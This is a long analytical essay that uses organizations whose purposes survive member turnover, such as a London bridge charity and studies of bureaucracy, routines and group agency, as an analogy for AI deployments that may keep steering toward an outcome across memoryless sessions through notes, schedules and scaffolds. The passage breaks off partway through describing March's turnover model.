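# Organizational purposes that outlast their members, as an analogy for AI steering across episodes

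## The question and the terms it needs

An organization can outlast its members and still pursue its founders' aim. Newcomers who never met the founders inherit the charter, rules and accounts, and carry on the work. Some AI systems now work in a similar way. Developers run a model for a while, stop it, and later restart it with no memory of the earlier run, yet the work may continue in one direction for weeks. The similarity suggests that an AI deployment could keep moving toward an outcome even though no agent in it lasts long enough to hold that outcome as a goal.

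City Bridge Foundation, a London charity, is an old example of the human case. It was founded almost 900 years ago to maintain London Bridge, and its money first came from rents, tolls and donations. In 1176 a cleric named Peter de Colechurch began a stone bridge that took 33 years to build. He died before it was finished, according to the City of London Corporation, the charity's sole trustee. The bridge stood for 655 years. Everyone who built it or collected its tolls is dead, and the bridge itself is gone, but the charity still maintains a London Bridge, along with four other Thames crossings. A supplemental Royal Charter of 2023 gave the charity more flexible powers and kept safeguards for the bridges, which the charity calls its primary object. Its aims have changed slightly. In 1995, according to the charity's timeline, the Charity Commission approved a second, ancillary purpose, tackling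 disadvantage across London, and the charity has since given away more than £840 million.

Suppose a programmer wants an AI agent to check each morning whether the outside software her program relies on is up to date. In Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, she writes the instructions once and picks a folder, a time, a model and a permission mode, which governs what the agent may do without asking her. The tool saves the instructions in a text file on her disk. According to Anthropic's documentation, the application starts a fresh session with those instructions at the scheduled time. By default, the session works on the folder in its current state, including any unfinished changes. If she edits the file, the next run follows the new instructions. If her computer sleeps for six days, the application starts one catch-up run when the computer wakes and skips the other missed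 runs.

The people who worked on the bridges in the twelfth century have all been replaced, but the AI agents that run on Tuesday and Wednesday may be the same model started twice. How much that matters depends on which parts of an AI deployment change between runs and which stay the same.

### The parts of an AI deployment

A language model consists largely of numbers called **weights**. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a large international group of experts, defines them as parameters that represent the strength of the connections in a network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and afterward they usually stay fixed. Together they determine how the model responds to any input. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a boundary between a model and the system around it, counts weights, but not prompts or searchable databases, as part of the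 model.

Runs differ mostly in the content of the **context window**, which is the text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, which covers both the input and the model's own output.

An **episode** is one bounded run of a model. It starts without memory of earlier runs unless something outside the weights supplies it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call language models "stateless" because a past exchange has no effect on the next one unless someone puts it back into the prompt. Anthropic's engineers call an episode a "session", and wrote in a post that VentureBeat quotes that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

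Where one episode ends is partly a design choice. When the context window fills up before the work is done, developers can use compaction, which summarizes the earlier text and lets the same session continue. They can also clear the window and start a fresh agent with a handoff file that records the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic contrasts the two methods in an engineering post and calls the second a context reset. The distinction is blurry because a model that continues after compaction also works from a summary of its earlier work.

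The **scaffold**, which engineers also call a "harness", is the software around a model that prompts it, stores its notes, gives it tools and starts it again. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, the tools, the management of context and the guardrails. A scaffold can be very simple. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by a research group at Northeastern University, describes agents whose scaffold keeps nearly everything in plain text files: a description of the agent's character, an operating manual, a long-term memory and a log for each day. At every turn, the software inserts the manual into the context window, which contains instructions to open the character and memory files. The model can rewrite all these files. About every thirty minutes, the scaffold starts the model again, whether or not anyone has written to it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* similarly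 gives the model a folder where it can create, edit and delete files across sessions.

A **deployment structure** is a scaffold plus the schedules, permissions, budgets, performance measures and people that keep it running. In the programmer's case, the additional parts include the morning trigger, the permission mode, whatever she pays for the service, and the programmer herself, who can pause the task or rewrite the file at any time.

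### Steering

Whether such an arrangement pursues an aim is easiest to judge by its behavior, since the intentions of a committee or a neural network are hard to observe. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviorist sense, if it keeps reorienting toward that outcome despite the obstacles it meets. He made no claim about inner states, and there was disagreement from the start about whether the components of such a system must themselves want the long-run outcome.

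**Steering** is a less psychological name for the same idea. It is behavior that keeps moving a situation toward an outcome and adapts when obstacles appear. The equivalent for a group is an organization's purpose, an outcome that its people work toward and redirect their work toward after a disturbance.

Steering differs from habit because it adapts. Joe Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* (2023) describes a spectrum. At one end are "sphex-ish" systems (named after a wasp known for its mechanical routines), whose brittle rules stop serving the apparent goal as soon as circumstances change a little. At the other end are systems that adjust to new circumstances in ways that still promote the goal. Carlsmith puts humans somewhere in the middle.

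Suppose the online catalogue that the programmer's agent consults moves to a new address. A script that uses the old address will fail every morning until someone repairs it. An agent that finds the new address, finishes the check and corrects its notes for the next day has steered. **Cross-episode steering** occurs when successive runs keep overcoming such obstacles in favor of the same outcome.

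An easy way to meet this definition is to give each morning's run the same instruction and let it steer by itself for half an hour, with no run building on another. In the harder and more interesting cases, the obstacle takes longer than one episode to get around, so Wednesday's run has to continue a detour that Tuesday's run left half finished. The stone bridge was such a case, because its designer died before it was finished.

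### Session turnover and model turnover

Member turnover happens in an office when people leave and others replace them. AI deployments have two similar kinds of change. In **session turnover**, a new episode of the same model takes over the work. In **model turnover**, a different model takes over.

Only model turnover resembles replacing one person with another. Session turnover is more like an employee losing all memory of the job each night and relying on her own notes the next morning. She keeps the same temperament, skills and blind spots, just as the model keeps the same weights. So if a project stays on course through a hundred session turnovers, the notes may have kept it there, or the weights may have disposed the model to make the same choices without any notes.

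Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a small example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the scaffold. When they later ran the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the habit was largely gone, and Anthropic dropped the resets in later work. The habit evidently came from Sonnet's weights and not from any handoff file, because it persisted in fresh sessions and mostly disappeared when the model changed.

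The model that runs a task can also change without anyone editing the task. In the scheduled tasks that Anthropic documents, a company user can leave the model set to an administrator's default. If the administrator changes that default, the next run uses a different model with the same file. This is still a somewhat smaller change than replacing a person, because successive models from one developer probably share much of their training and may have more in common than two strangers who hold the same job ten years apart.

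### The analogy as an argument

One more term completes the set. A carrier is whatever passes an aim from those who leave to those who arrive: a record, a procedure or an incentive. The analogy then comes to this:

1. Some organizations keep steering toward an aim through the complete turnover of their members.
2. Records, procedures and incentives carry the aim, and no continuing member does.
3. AI deployments have counterparts to these carriers that can do the same work from one episode to the next.
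4. The whole arrangement of model, scaffold and deployment structure need not itself be a persisting agent.

Therefore, cross-episode steering could exist without a persisting agent.

The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. The two premises about organizations make premise 3 plausible because they give a case where carriers already hold an outcome steady as members change. If someone showed directly, in a running deployment, that notes and schedules do the same as one model replaces another, the argument would not need the premises about organizations.

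The conclusion is only that AI could steer in this way, so one working example would be enough to establish it, even one that researchers deliberately built in a laboratory. Whether deployed AI does steer in this way, how often, toward what and for how long are separate questions that only observation of real deployments can answer. Someone could accept all four premises and still think that most AI agents lose track of their goals within a week.

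For premise 1, one well-documented organization is enough, and City Bridge Foundation is a fair candidate. It does not show how often purposes survive, because people notice the charity for its age, while organizations that dissolved or drifted into other business after forty years tend to go unnoticed. The evidence also has to show correction, so an unchanged mission statement is weak support. A case in which people returned diverted money or attention to the founding task is much stronger. The grants that began in 1995 were a mild diversion of this kind, and the bridges remained the first priority, at least on paper.

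Premise 2 is harder to test because offices seldom replace everyone at once. A newcomer usually works beside longer-serving colleagues for years, so the aim might pass by word of mouth rather than through the records. Cases in which the colleagues leave but the records remain, or the reverse, would help distinguish the two.

AI experiments can arrange such cases deliberately, so they are useful for premise 3. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built teams of coding agents that turn recurring trouble into standing rules, such as requiring review of any change to a shared interface. It kept the rules separate from the agents' private memories and from the shared work. It then had fresh agents build a new product without the old code or the earlier agents' histories. Without inherited rules, the fresh teams scored 25.4% on a measure of whether the software behaved correctly. They scored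 34.6% when they had the rules as readable text, and 41.2% when the rules were also built into the software that assigns and checks the work.

So a rule can stay useful after the agents that wrote it are gone. But the newcomers here inherited a way of working, while each task supplied the aim. The new agents also all ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the trial did not vary the weights. A sharper test of premise 3 would keep the aim only in the carriers, change the model, introduce an obstacle, and check whether the work returns to that aim.

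Incentives look like the weakest part of premise 3. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, a framework for designing organizations of AI agents, warns that employment, status, morale and career do not automatically transfer to model instances. Zhu would borrow a mechanism from human organizations only after identifying the problem it solves there and checking that agents have the same problem. A salary gives a bridge keeper a reason to care about the bridge next year, but an episode that ends at half past nine is too short for a salary to work this way. Budgets and performance measures might still have a similar effect from outside, if people keep running the agents that score well and retire the others, but this needs to be demonstrated.

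Whether premise 4 holds depends as much on what counts as an agent as on any experiment. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents as computational entities that persist over time, and Bau Lab calls its agents persistent because each has its own workspace, files and memory. If that is enough, any scaffold with a memory folder is a persisting agent, and premise 4 is false for it by definition. Perrier and Bennett set a stricter standard, under which an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, hold together over time, remain identifiable as the same agent across separate runs, and act consistently. They argue that agents made from language models struggle to meet these conditions even with external memory. If they are right, premise 4 is easy to grant for most current systems.

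A verdict that changes with the definition is of little use, but Perrier and Bennett suggest testing whether an observer could recognize the same agent from one run to the next by its behavior. A scaffold as a whole might pass that test even if no episode in it does. They note that corporations also have no body and get their identity from stable institutional practices such as the law. This is one reason some philosophers count certain organizations as group agents, with beliefs and aims of their own.

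## What makes a purpose belong to an organization and not only to its members

An organization's purpose can mean what its managers want, what it measures, what its members learn to do, or what it rewards, and these often differ. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) describes an insurance company where they differed a good deal. Managers wanted the clerks in one division to pay surgical claims accurately, and they measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained, but those who received too much often kept quiet. Clerks also had to pay a set share of claims within two days, which left little time to write to a doctor about an unclear bill. New clerks soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" Accuracy made little difference to their pay, since an outstanding clerk got a 5 percent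 raise and an ordinary one got 4 percent. But a clerk who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise.

Accurate payment was the **official goal**, or at least a departmental version of one. OpenStax's management textbook chapter *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements* describes official goals as the general aims that an organization announces in its charter, annual report and public statements. They are usually ambiguous, because many different people have to accept them. In 1961 the sociologist Charles Perrow contrasted them with **operative goals**, the ends that an organization's actual operating policies serve. According to UNC's sociology course notes, *SOCI110 Module 2*, official goals provide legitimacy, while operative goals guide decisions and supply the standards for judging performance. The claims division's procedures suggest that its operative goal was to pay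 quickly and avoid complaints.

The division's work presumably left some policyholders with more money than the company owed them, but nobody in the division was trying to enrich policyholders. The clerks wanted to keep their raises, which mostly required them to come to work on time.

Official and operative goals can diverge for years without any announcement. Perrow followed a general hospital in which control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators. Its official statements changed only gradually, but its policies changed sharply several times. The hospital went from concentrating on poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class ones, both Jewish and gentile, and it put more into research relative to teaching. Someone who read only the official statements would have missed most of this, so the operative goal is the one to look for when asking whether a purpose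 has survived. The charter still matters where someone can use it to make policy match the official goal again, as a court or a regulator sometimes does.

Members can also serve the operative goal while wanting something quite different. Kerr compares American soldiers in the Second World War and Vietnam, admitting some oversimplification. In both wars the army wanted to win and most soldiers at the front wanted to get home alive, but the soldiers' wish supported the army's aim only in the Second World War. A soldier in that war went home when it was won, so he had a selfish reason to take the next hill. In Vietnam he went home when his tour ended, whether or not anyone had taken the hill.

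### Replacing the members and disturbing the work

One test of whether a purpose belongs to an organization, and not only to its current members, is whether new people in the same roles would bring the work back toward the same outcome after something knocked it off course. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, sets a similar requirement. On his account, a corporation or church must have a settled way of adjusting its attitudes when circumstances change, and this must hold up when its personnel change.

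When an organization's members are replaced, purposes that were only their own disappear. If a village choir folds when its two enthusiasts move away, the purpose was probably theirs. But a purpose can also survive because the new members already share it. A choir that admits only people who already love Bach will go on singing Bach, which shows little about what it would do with singers who had no preference. The soldiers are a better example of a purpose that belongs to the organization, because few of the men who arrived at the front cared most about winning.

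The disturbance half of the test distinguishes an organization's purposes from its side effects and habits. A hospital may keep the flower shop across the road in business for decades, but if the shop closes, nobody at the hospital will try to reopen it. Or suppose clerks send a monthly report to an office that closed years ago. The routine has continued through several changes of staff, so it easily passes the replacement half of the test. It fails the disturbance half because nobody looked for another reader or asked what the report was for when the office closed.

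Pettit makes a similar distinction between a sunflower and a simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright on a table. The robot has to register the size, shape, distance and direction of each bottle and allow for them. The clerks' report is closer to the sunflower, which turns reliably toward the sun but copes with only one kind of change.

People can also share an aim without being organized to pursue it. In another of Pettit's examples, strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water and reach her by forming a human chain. Pettit argues that nothing about the group settles what plan it would have made if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A corporation or a club has procedures for making plans, so such questions usually have an answer, at least within the range of situations it is organized to handle.

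Survival is harder to separate from purpose, because an organization can steer toward survival itself. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that competition among corporations leaves behind those that tend to preserve themselves. A firm that has escaped bankruptcy three times under three sets of managers passes the test, but perhaps only for the purpose of staying in business. To find out whether it has any other purpose, one needs a disturbance in which pursuing that purpose would endanger the firm's survival.

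Two American movements met disturbances of this sort. The Townsend organization campaigned on behalf of older people, and when it declined, its leaders went along with a change from political action to recreation. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union lost its victory over alcohol when Prohibition ended. It could have revived its older and broader welfare work, but it held to temperance and shrank. On this evidence, the Townsend leaders put survival first and the temperance union did not. It is less clear that temperance belonged to the union as an organization, because the women who stayed may have been those who cared most about temperance. Only the replacement half of the test could settle that.

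A good disturbance also distinguishes between possible purposes. As long as overpaid policyholders didn't complain, a claims division that wanted to avoid complaints would have behaved much like one that wanted to be generous. If those policyholders had started sending angry letters, only the division that wanted to avoid complaints would have checked its bills more carefully.

The result also depends on how the observer describes the outcome. Perrow's hospital kept to the purpose of treating the sick, but not to the narrower one of treating poor Jewish patients. Almost any organization will pass if the observer can choose a vague enough description afterward. The observer should therefore choose the description beforehand and make it narrow enough that the organization could fail.

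### Roles, and rules for what counts as a decision

The philosopher Peter French's 1979 account of organizations helps explain how an organization could pass this test. He argued that every corporation has a **corporate internal decision structure** with two parts. The first is a chart of roles that lays out the "stations and levels" of power in the company, in the words of teaching notes from Youngstown State University. The second is a set of rules for recognizing when the actions of people in those roles count as a decision of the corporation. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) explains that in French's view this structure subordinates and combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision.

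French's own example was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. Executives receive many reports from various departments, and then they vote. Under the company's rules, their vote is Gulf Oil's decision, whatever private reasons each of them has. An executive who votes yes only to please his boss still helps to make the company's decision. French added that the company acts for its own reasons when the act carries out its established policy.

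The chart matters for member turnover because it lists positions, and a position can pass from one person to another. A new treasurer can sign what the old treasurer could sign. Even the most powerful person may be replaceable in this way. Kuipers points out that Apple removed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He grants that one could equally describe the event as a political struggle among senior managers.

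A decision structure does not keep a purpose constant by itself. A board could adopt a new aim every year under the same organization chart and voting rules, and each change would be a valid corporate decision. If the purpose lasts, it must be because of the policies people check their decisions against and whatever makes them check. French also wanted to show that corporations are moral agents that people can hold responsible for what they do, which is a much bigger claim than that roles outlast the people in them.

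### Conditions for a group agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit set out a more general standard in *Group Agency* (2011). According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they count something as an agent if it has representations of how things are, motivations such as desires or preferences, and a capacity to process both and act on them. They regard these three conditions as jointly sufficient, so an agent need not be conscious.

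A bridge charity could meet the conditions literally. Its inspection reports represent the state of the bridges, and its governing documents and budget set out the state they should be in. Its trustees and engineers compare the two and hire contractors when a pier falls short. The conditions also allow for error, since a charity with a mistaken report may repair the wrong pier.

List and Pettit's main argument that these "group" attitudes are more than a tally of what the members think is a puzzle called the **discursive dilemma**. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Each judge reasons correctly from his or her own view of the facts.

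| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of three judges may accept that there was a contract, two may accept that the defendant broke it, and two may still reject liability. The majority opinions then contradict one another, although no judge has made a mistake. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the modern discussion to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on court decisions, and finds earlier versions from 1922 and 1952. List and Pettit were the first to analyze such cases mathematically, in 2002.

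The contradiction arises because no judge belongs to all three majorities. A and B form the majority for a contract, A and C the majority for a breach, and B and C the majority against liability. Two majority opinions alone could not contradict each other, because any two majorities of the same judges share at least one judge, who would then hold contradictory opinions.

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) states a general theorem that majority voting always gives consistent results if and only if every inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda contains an inconsistent subset of at most two. The judges' agenda fails this condition because "there was a contract", "the defendant broke it" and "the defendant is not liable" are inconsistent together, but any two of them are compatible.

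The court therefore needs a rule, and *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* describes two that researchers have discussed from the start. Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the premises and the court draws the conclusion that follows, which in this case is that the defendant is liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on the conclusion, so the court finds the defendant not liable and takes no position on the premises. A court that has to give reasons for its judgments may well prefer the premise-based procedure, and would then reach a verdict that two of its three judges personally reject.

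Suppose that liability also requires a third condition, and that each judge rejects a different one of the three. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the defendant is liable under the premise-based procedure, even though all three judges believe the opposite. This supports a remark on Minds Online, a philosophy site, that few or even none of a group's members may share the beliefs and desires that explain what the group does.

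The example so far involves three people voting on one day, so it doesn't show what happens when members change. Suppose the trustees of a bridge charity resolve that it must repair any pier its engineers rate unsafe. Six years later, a board with mostly new members votes to accept a report that rates a pier unsafe. If the board treats both resolutions as binding, it has to pay for the repair, even if most current trustees would rather spend the money on something else. The departed trustees still affect the outcome through the resolution recorded in the minutes.

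But the old resolution has this effect only while the current trustees go along with it, and they could repeal it at the next meeting. The dilemma shows that a group's conclusion can differ from what most members conclude for themselves, but it doesn't show that a group will stick to its earlier commitments when they become inconvenient.

### The individualist reply

Some philosophers deny that organizations literally have aims of their own. Fourie considers Manuel Velasquez's objection to French the strongest sustained one. Velasquez argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that the corporation carries out their intentions and to some extent shapes them. In his view, beliefs and purposes literally reside in conscious minds, so people who speak of a company's intention are either drawing an analogy or, as in law, agreeing to treat the company as if it had one.

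Kirk Ludwig has worked out in more detail how talk of institutions might reduce to talk of people. On his account, an institution acts when individuals act in roles within it, and different individuals can fill those roles at different times. The roles exist because people accept that whoever holds a certain position may do certain things. Saying that the Supreme Court ruled one way in 1896 and the opposite way in 1954 describes two sets of justices and does not require a single being that changed its mind. Long projects can be treated the same way. Many people built the old stone bridge in London, each doing part of the work.

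This approach can also account for the discursive dilemma. The three judges accept a procedure, and each casts votes knowing how the court will combine them. The verdict may surprise them, but it can be explained entirely by their votes and their willingness to abide by the procedure.

Pettit accepts much of this. He holds that human group agents work only because their members intentionally do what their roles require, unlike ants or bees, which act more or less mechanically. The members need not share the group's aim or even be willing. A worker who joins a company to avoid starvation still counts as a member, as long as she foresees that her work contributes to what the company does. So both sides accept that people do all the work, many of them for private reasons. They disagree about whether there is an agent in addition to the people, their roles and their rules.

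Reducing an organization's purpose to its members' intentions looks plausible for any single decision. It is less informative about a long series of decisions, because somebody has to tell the later occupants of a role what its goal is. Suppose a bridge's designer dies and the people who take over continue building it. An individualist has to explain why their separate intentions lined up, and will probably cite the half-built piers, the funds set aside for the work and the duties attached to the job. A believer in group agents would cite the same things.

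### Attributing aims in order to predict behavior

**Interpretivism** avoids some of this dispute by focusing on how attributing an aim helps an observer. Its best-known form comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer takes what he called the intentional stance toward a system by predicting what it would do if it had certain beliefs and desires. List (2025) explains in *Can AI systems have free will?* that Dennett counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system by definition. Deborah Tollefsen has applied a similar approach to groups.

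An observer who has never met the trustees of the bridge charity learns that an inspection has found a serious crack. She predicts that the charity will soon hire engineers, and she is probably right. To predict this from the trustees' personal wishes, she would need to know a great deal about each of them, and she would have to start again whenever one retired. Attributing the purpose to the charity is more useful because the prediction then doesn't depend on who the trustees are.

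List finds Dennett's definition too dependent on the observer. He treats the success of an intentional explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. He compares this to a driving license, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not itself the ability to drive. He applies the same realism to firms, courts and states. According to Fourie, List argues that social scientists represent such bodies as goal-directed and could not otherwise make sense of their behavior.

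Successful predictions under ordinary conditions are weak evidence for an attributed aim. "The clerks aim to be generous" and "the clerks aim to avoid complaints" normally predict the same payments. We can also predict a sunflower's movements quite well by saying that it wants to face the sun. An attributed aim deserves more trust if it still predicts correctly after the staff have changed and the usual methods have stopped working. Both interpretivists and realists such as List therefore have good reason to use the replacement-and-disturbance test.

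### What premise 2 requires

Premise 2 is that records, procedures and incentives carry an organization's aim, and that no continuing member does. It presupposes premise 1, that some organizations keep steering toward an aim as their members change, so both premises require an operative goal that passes the test. Premise 2 also depends on French's observation that roles and rules can outlast the people who occupy and follow them, but not on his claim that corporations are moral agents. Ludwig could accept premise 2, since it explains only how successive people come to work toward the same outcome. An interpretivist could accept it too.

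It also does not need List and Pettit's view that some organizations are agents in their own right. That view is awkward for the larger argument. If the bridge charity is itself an agent, then an agent has persisted for centuries, with changing people as its parts. The charity would still show that an aim can outlast every member, but it would no longer be an example of steering without a persisting agent. Anyone who holds this view would also have to ask whether an AI deployment is a group agent, which a later section discusses. The larger argument is safer if it relies on the weaker claim about roles and rules.

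The more serious threat to premise 2 is that colleagues may pass the aim on by word of mouth. Kuipers gives some reason to expect this, since he believes that most of a corporation's knowledge, including its culture, is in the minds and skills of its members. If the corporation's aim is also in their minds and skills, premise 2 is false of that corporation, even though every member eventually leaves.

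## How records, procedures and incentives pass a purpose to newcomers

Suppose a bridge charity hires a new inspector who never meets her predecessor. If she still looks for cracks and gets them repaired, she must have learned the job's purpose from something other than him. It may have been the files in her office, the inspection procedure, or the discovery that careful reports lead to a raise, though none of these is enough to learn much from alone. Most newcomers also have older colleagues to ask, so it is easy to credit the files with what the colleagues taught them.

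### Records

A charter sets out an outcome, such as a bridge that people can cross safely. Minutes show what earlier boards decided to do about it, and accounts show how much money they put aside. These records have an effect only if somebody keeps them and can find them again, and if whoever reads them has the authority to act on them.

The German sociologist Max Weber counted files among the defining features of modern administration. In the 1968 translation reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, he describes offices that keep their documents in original or draft form and employ junior officials and scribes of all sorts. He was describing an **ideal type**, a simplified model that real offices match only in part. His wife Marianne published the description in 1921/22, after his death (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*).

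Some members, such as an inspector, can rely on a manual if its writer had read the charter. But whoever approves manuals or budgets has to reread the charter, preferably on a fixed date, because a board that waits until it suspects a problem may never consult it.

Records also leave out many of the reasons for decisions, because people write down decisions more readily than the arguments behind them. Suppose the minutes require an inspection of the piers every May. The old board chose May because the spring floods were over by then, but the secretary didn't record that. Forty years later, a dam upstream shifts the high water to autumn. A newcomer who has only the minutes won't know why the board chose May, so she will inspect then and miss the damage.

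*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research, argues that organizational habits pass on the lessons of past experience to people who weren't there, but not the experience itself. This saves a lot of time while conditions stay the same. When conditions change, newcomers need some of the history to know which lessons still apply.

### Offices that outlast their holders

Someone has to read an organization's records, and Weber's account of the office explains how the organization keeps filling that role. Rules assign fixed duties and limited powers to a position. The official who fills it uses the organization's money and equipment, which he keeps separate from his own, and follows general rules that another trained person could learn. When he leaves, the duties, powers, files and budget stay for his successor. In Weber's model, his superiors always fill the vacancy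 rather than take over the work themselves.

A vassal was loyal to a particular lord, but a modern official, in Weber's account, accepts a duty to the purpose of the office in return for a secure living. That duty continues when his superior dies, and his successor takes on the same one.

This arrangement preserves positions more reliably than purposes. In another English translation of the passage, Weber says in *Bureaucracy* that an office tends to continue under another holder even after it has fulfilled its task. For example, the bridge inspector's post could remain after the bridge is gone.

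### Routines as memory

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave procedures a larger role in their 1982 book. They compared a firm's routines to a person's skills and held that firms "remember by doing", according to AcaWiki's summary of the book, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*. A firm that makes the same repair every month retains the skill because some employees keep practicing it while others watch.

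Levitt and March use "routine" broadly, for rules, conventions, strategies and technologies, and for the beliefs that support or contradict them. They hold that routines do not depend on the particular people who carry them out, and can survive considerable turnover. Newcomers learn them through training, imitation and professional education, and sometimes bring them from another employer.

Remembering by doing works badly for rare tasks. Inspectors who walk the bridge every month teach one another the route without trying. But if the bearings need replacing only every forty years, probably nobody on the staff has done it, so the charity depends on its drawings and reports.

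*Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) adapts a distinction from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The **ostensive** aspect of a routine is the general idea of it, and the **performative** aspect is what particular people do on a given occasion. At the charity, the ostensive aspect is "the May inspection" as the staff would describe it to a visitor. The performative aspect is what the new inspector did last Tuesday, when she started from the south bank because rain had made the north stairs slippery. The written manual is separate from both. People may use it to learn the idea or to check a performance, or they may ignore it.

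Performances can change the idea. If the inspector starts from the south bank for five years and trains two assistants to do the same, that becomes the way to inspect the bridge. Feldman and Pentland argued against the usual view that routines cause inertia. Feldman's *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (2000) had already described routines, including one for hiring, that changed as participants responded to how the last round had gone. Pentland, D'Adderio and Lazaric describe a branch of research that grew from these ideas, much of it based on close observation of people at work. The ostensive aspect has remained hard to define, and Feldman later moved away from the original definition and wrote of "patterning", something people do as they act.

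A purpose can benefit from this flexibility, because people often have to change the steps to keep reaching the same outcome. *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change* (Goodman and Dean, 1982) describes a workplace that wanted its shifts to communicate better. At first each crew member talked to his counterpart on the next shift. In the second year they talked only when there were production problems, and later each crew sent one representative. Goodman and Dean don't conclude from the drop in conversations that the practice was dying, because people may adapt a practice while it still does the same job.

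The same flexibility can let an organization lose a purpose without anyone deciding to drop it. Suppose the inspector skips the last pier whenever it rains, and her assistants learn that this is normal. Nothing in the routine will correct the omission. Someone has to compare the inspections with the state of the bridge, and needs a reason to do so.

### Incentives

Hiring, promotion and budgets can supply that reason. Hiring determines who joins, and promotion determines who will train later newcomers and rewrite the manuals. Budgets keep some activities going and leave others without enough money, whoever does them.

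Weber's official normally has a job for life, a salary that depends on rank, a pension, and the prospect of promotion. According to University of Minnesota Duluth's *Sociological Theory*, the sociologist Robert Merton held that such rewards exist to secure devoted performance of official duties regardless of outside pressure. A bridge inspector who cares only about her pension will still report a crack if she could lose it for missing one. Her successor will do the same for the same reason, and neither has to care about bridge safety. But this works only if the reward goes to people who find cracks. If managers reward short reports, as Kerr's insurance company rewarded quick payments, every newcomer will write short reports too.

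Weber's history of official pay shows that an organization can lose its purpose by changing how it pays people, even if all its files are intact. A ruler who was short of money might let an official live off the taxes he collected. Some officials kept their salary and handed over the rest, while others handed over a fixed sum and kept whatever was left, so they profited from any extra tax they collected. Some states sold offices outright, and Weber notes that the sale of army commissions lasted well into the nineteenth century. The more an official's income came from such rights, the more he owned his office and the less he answered to anyone above him. Weber concluded that a lasting bureaucracy needs a continuous revenue from which to pay its staff.

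Goodman and Dean doubt that rewards and sanctions are enough to institutionalize a behavior. They distinguish public performance of a behavior from private acceptance of it, and think some private acceptance is also necessary. In their scheme, people first learn about a behavior, then perform it, come to like it, see that others approve of it, and finally share the values behind it. They also observe that many projects in the preceding decade to improve working life and productivity began well but did not last.

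They are probably right about work that is hard to check. A reluctant inspector will look carefully at the piers her supervisor can see, but perhaps not at the others. The supervisor and the manager who checks on him may also be working for their pensions. At some point the organization needs someone who wants the bridge to stand, or an outsider, such as an insurer or a regulator, who loses something if it falls. That person need not be the same one each decade, so premise 2 can still hold. But incentives pass on a purpose only if the people who set them keep tying them to the outcome.

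### What leaves with the people

Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* summarizes James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson's 1991 proposal that an organization stores its memory in five places. Here are the five, with examples from the bridge charity and what would probably happen if all the inspectors left in the same week.

| Place | Example | If every inspector leaves |
|---|---|---|
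| Individuals | One inspector knows that the third pier has always sounded hollow | Gone, unless she told someone or wrote it down |
| Culture | The staff share a sense of which cracks are worrying | Survives only as far as other staff share it |
| Transformations (procedures) | A set of steps turns an inspection into a repair order | The written steps remain, but nobody has practiced them |
| Structures (roles) | A chief inspector reports to the board | The post remains, empty |
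| Ecology (the physical workplace) | A walkway under the deck leads past every bearing | Remains |

Walsh and Ungson's scheme includes archives outside the organization but has no separate place for the organization's own files. Those files belong in any list of what stays behind when members leave.

An organization loses the reasons for its practices more easily than the practices themselves. A walkway past a bridge's bearings will still lead the next inspector to them, but it won't help her decide whether to close the bridge. If only one inspector has left, the others can explain how to make that decision. Culture can therefore survive the loss of important people if they leave gradually, and the rate of turnover may matter as much as the total number of people who leave.

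### March's model of a code and its members

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, James March (1991) simulates how different rates of turnover affect an organization with an official **code** of beliefs and practices. The code changes as members come and go. The model is about knowledge, so applying it to purpose takes some care.

Reality consists of m = 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1 at random. Each of n = 50 members has a belief about every fact, which is 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. Members start with random beliefs, and the code starts with no opinions. Nobody can observe reality directly. The model has four main rates:

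- p₁ is the chance, in each period, that a member who disagrees with the code on some point adopts the code's position. March calls this socialization.
- p₂ governs how readily the code changes to match the members who know more than it does.
- p₃ is the chance that a member leaves in a given period and a newcomer with random beliefs arrives.
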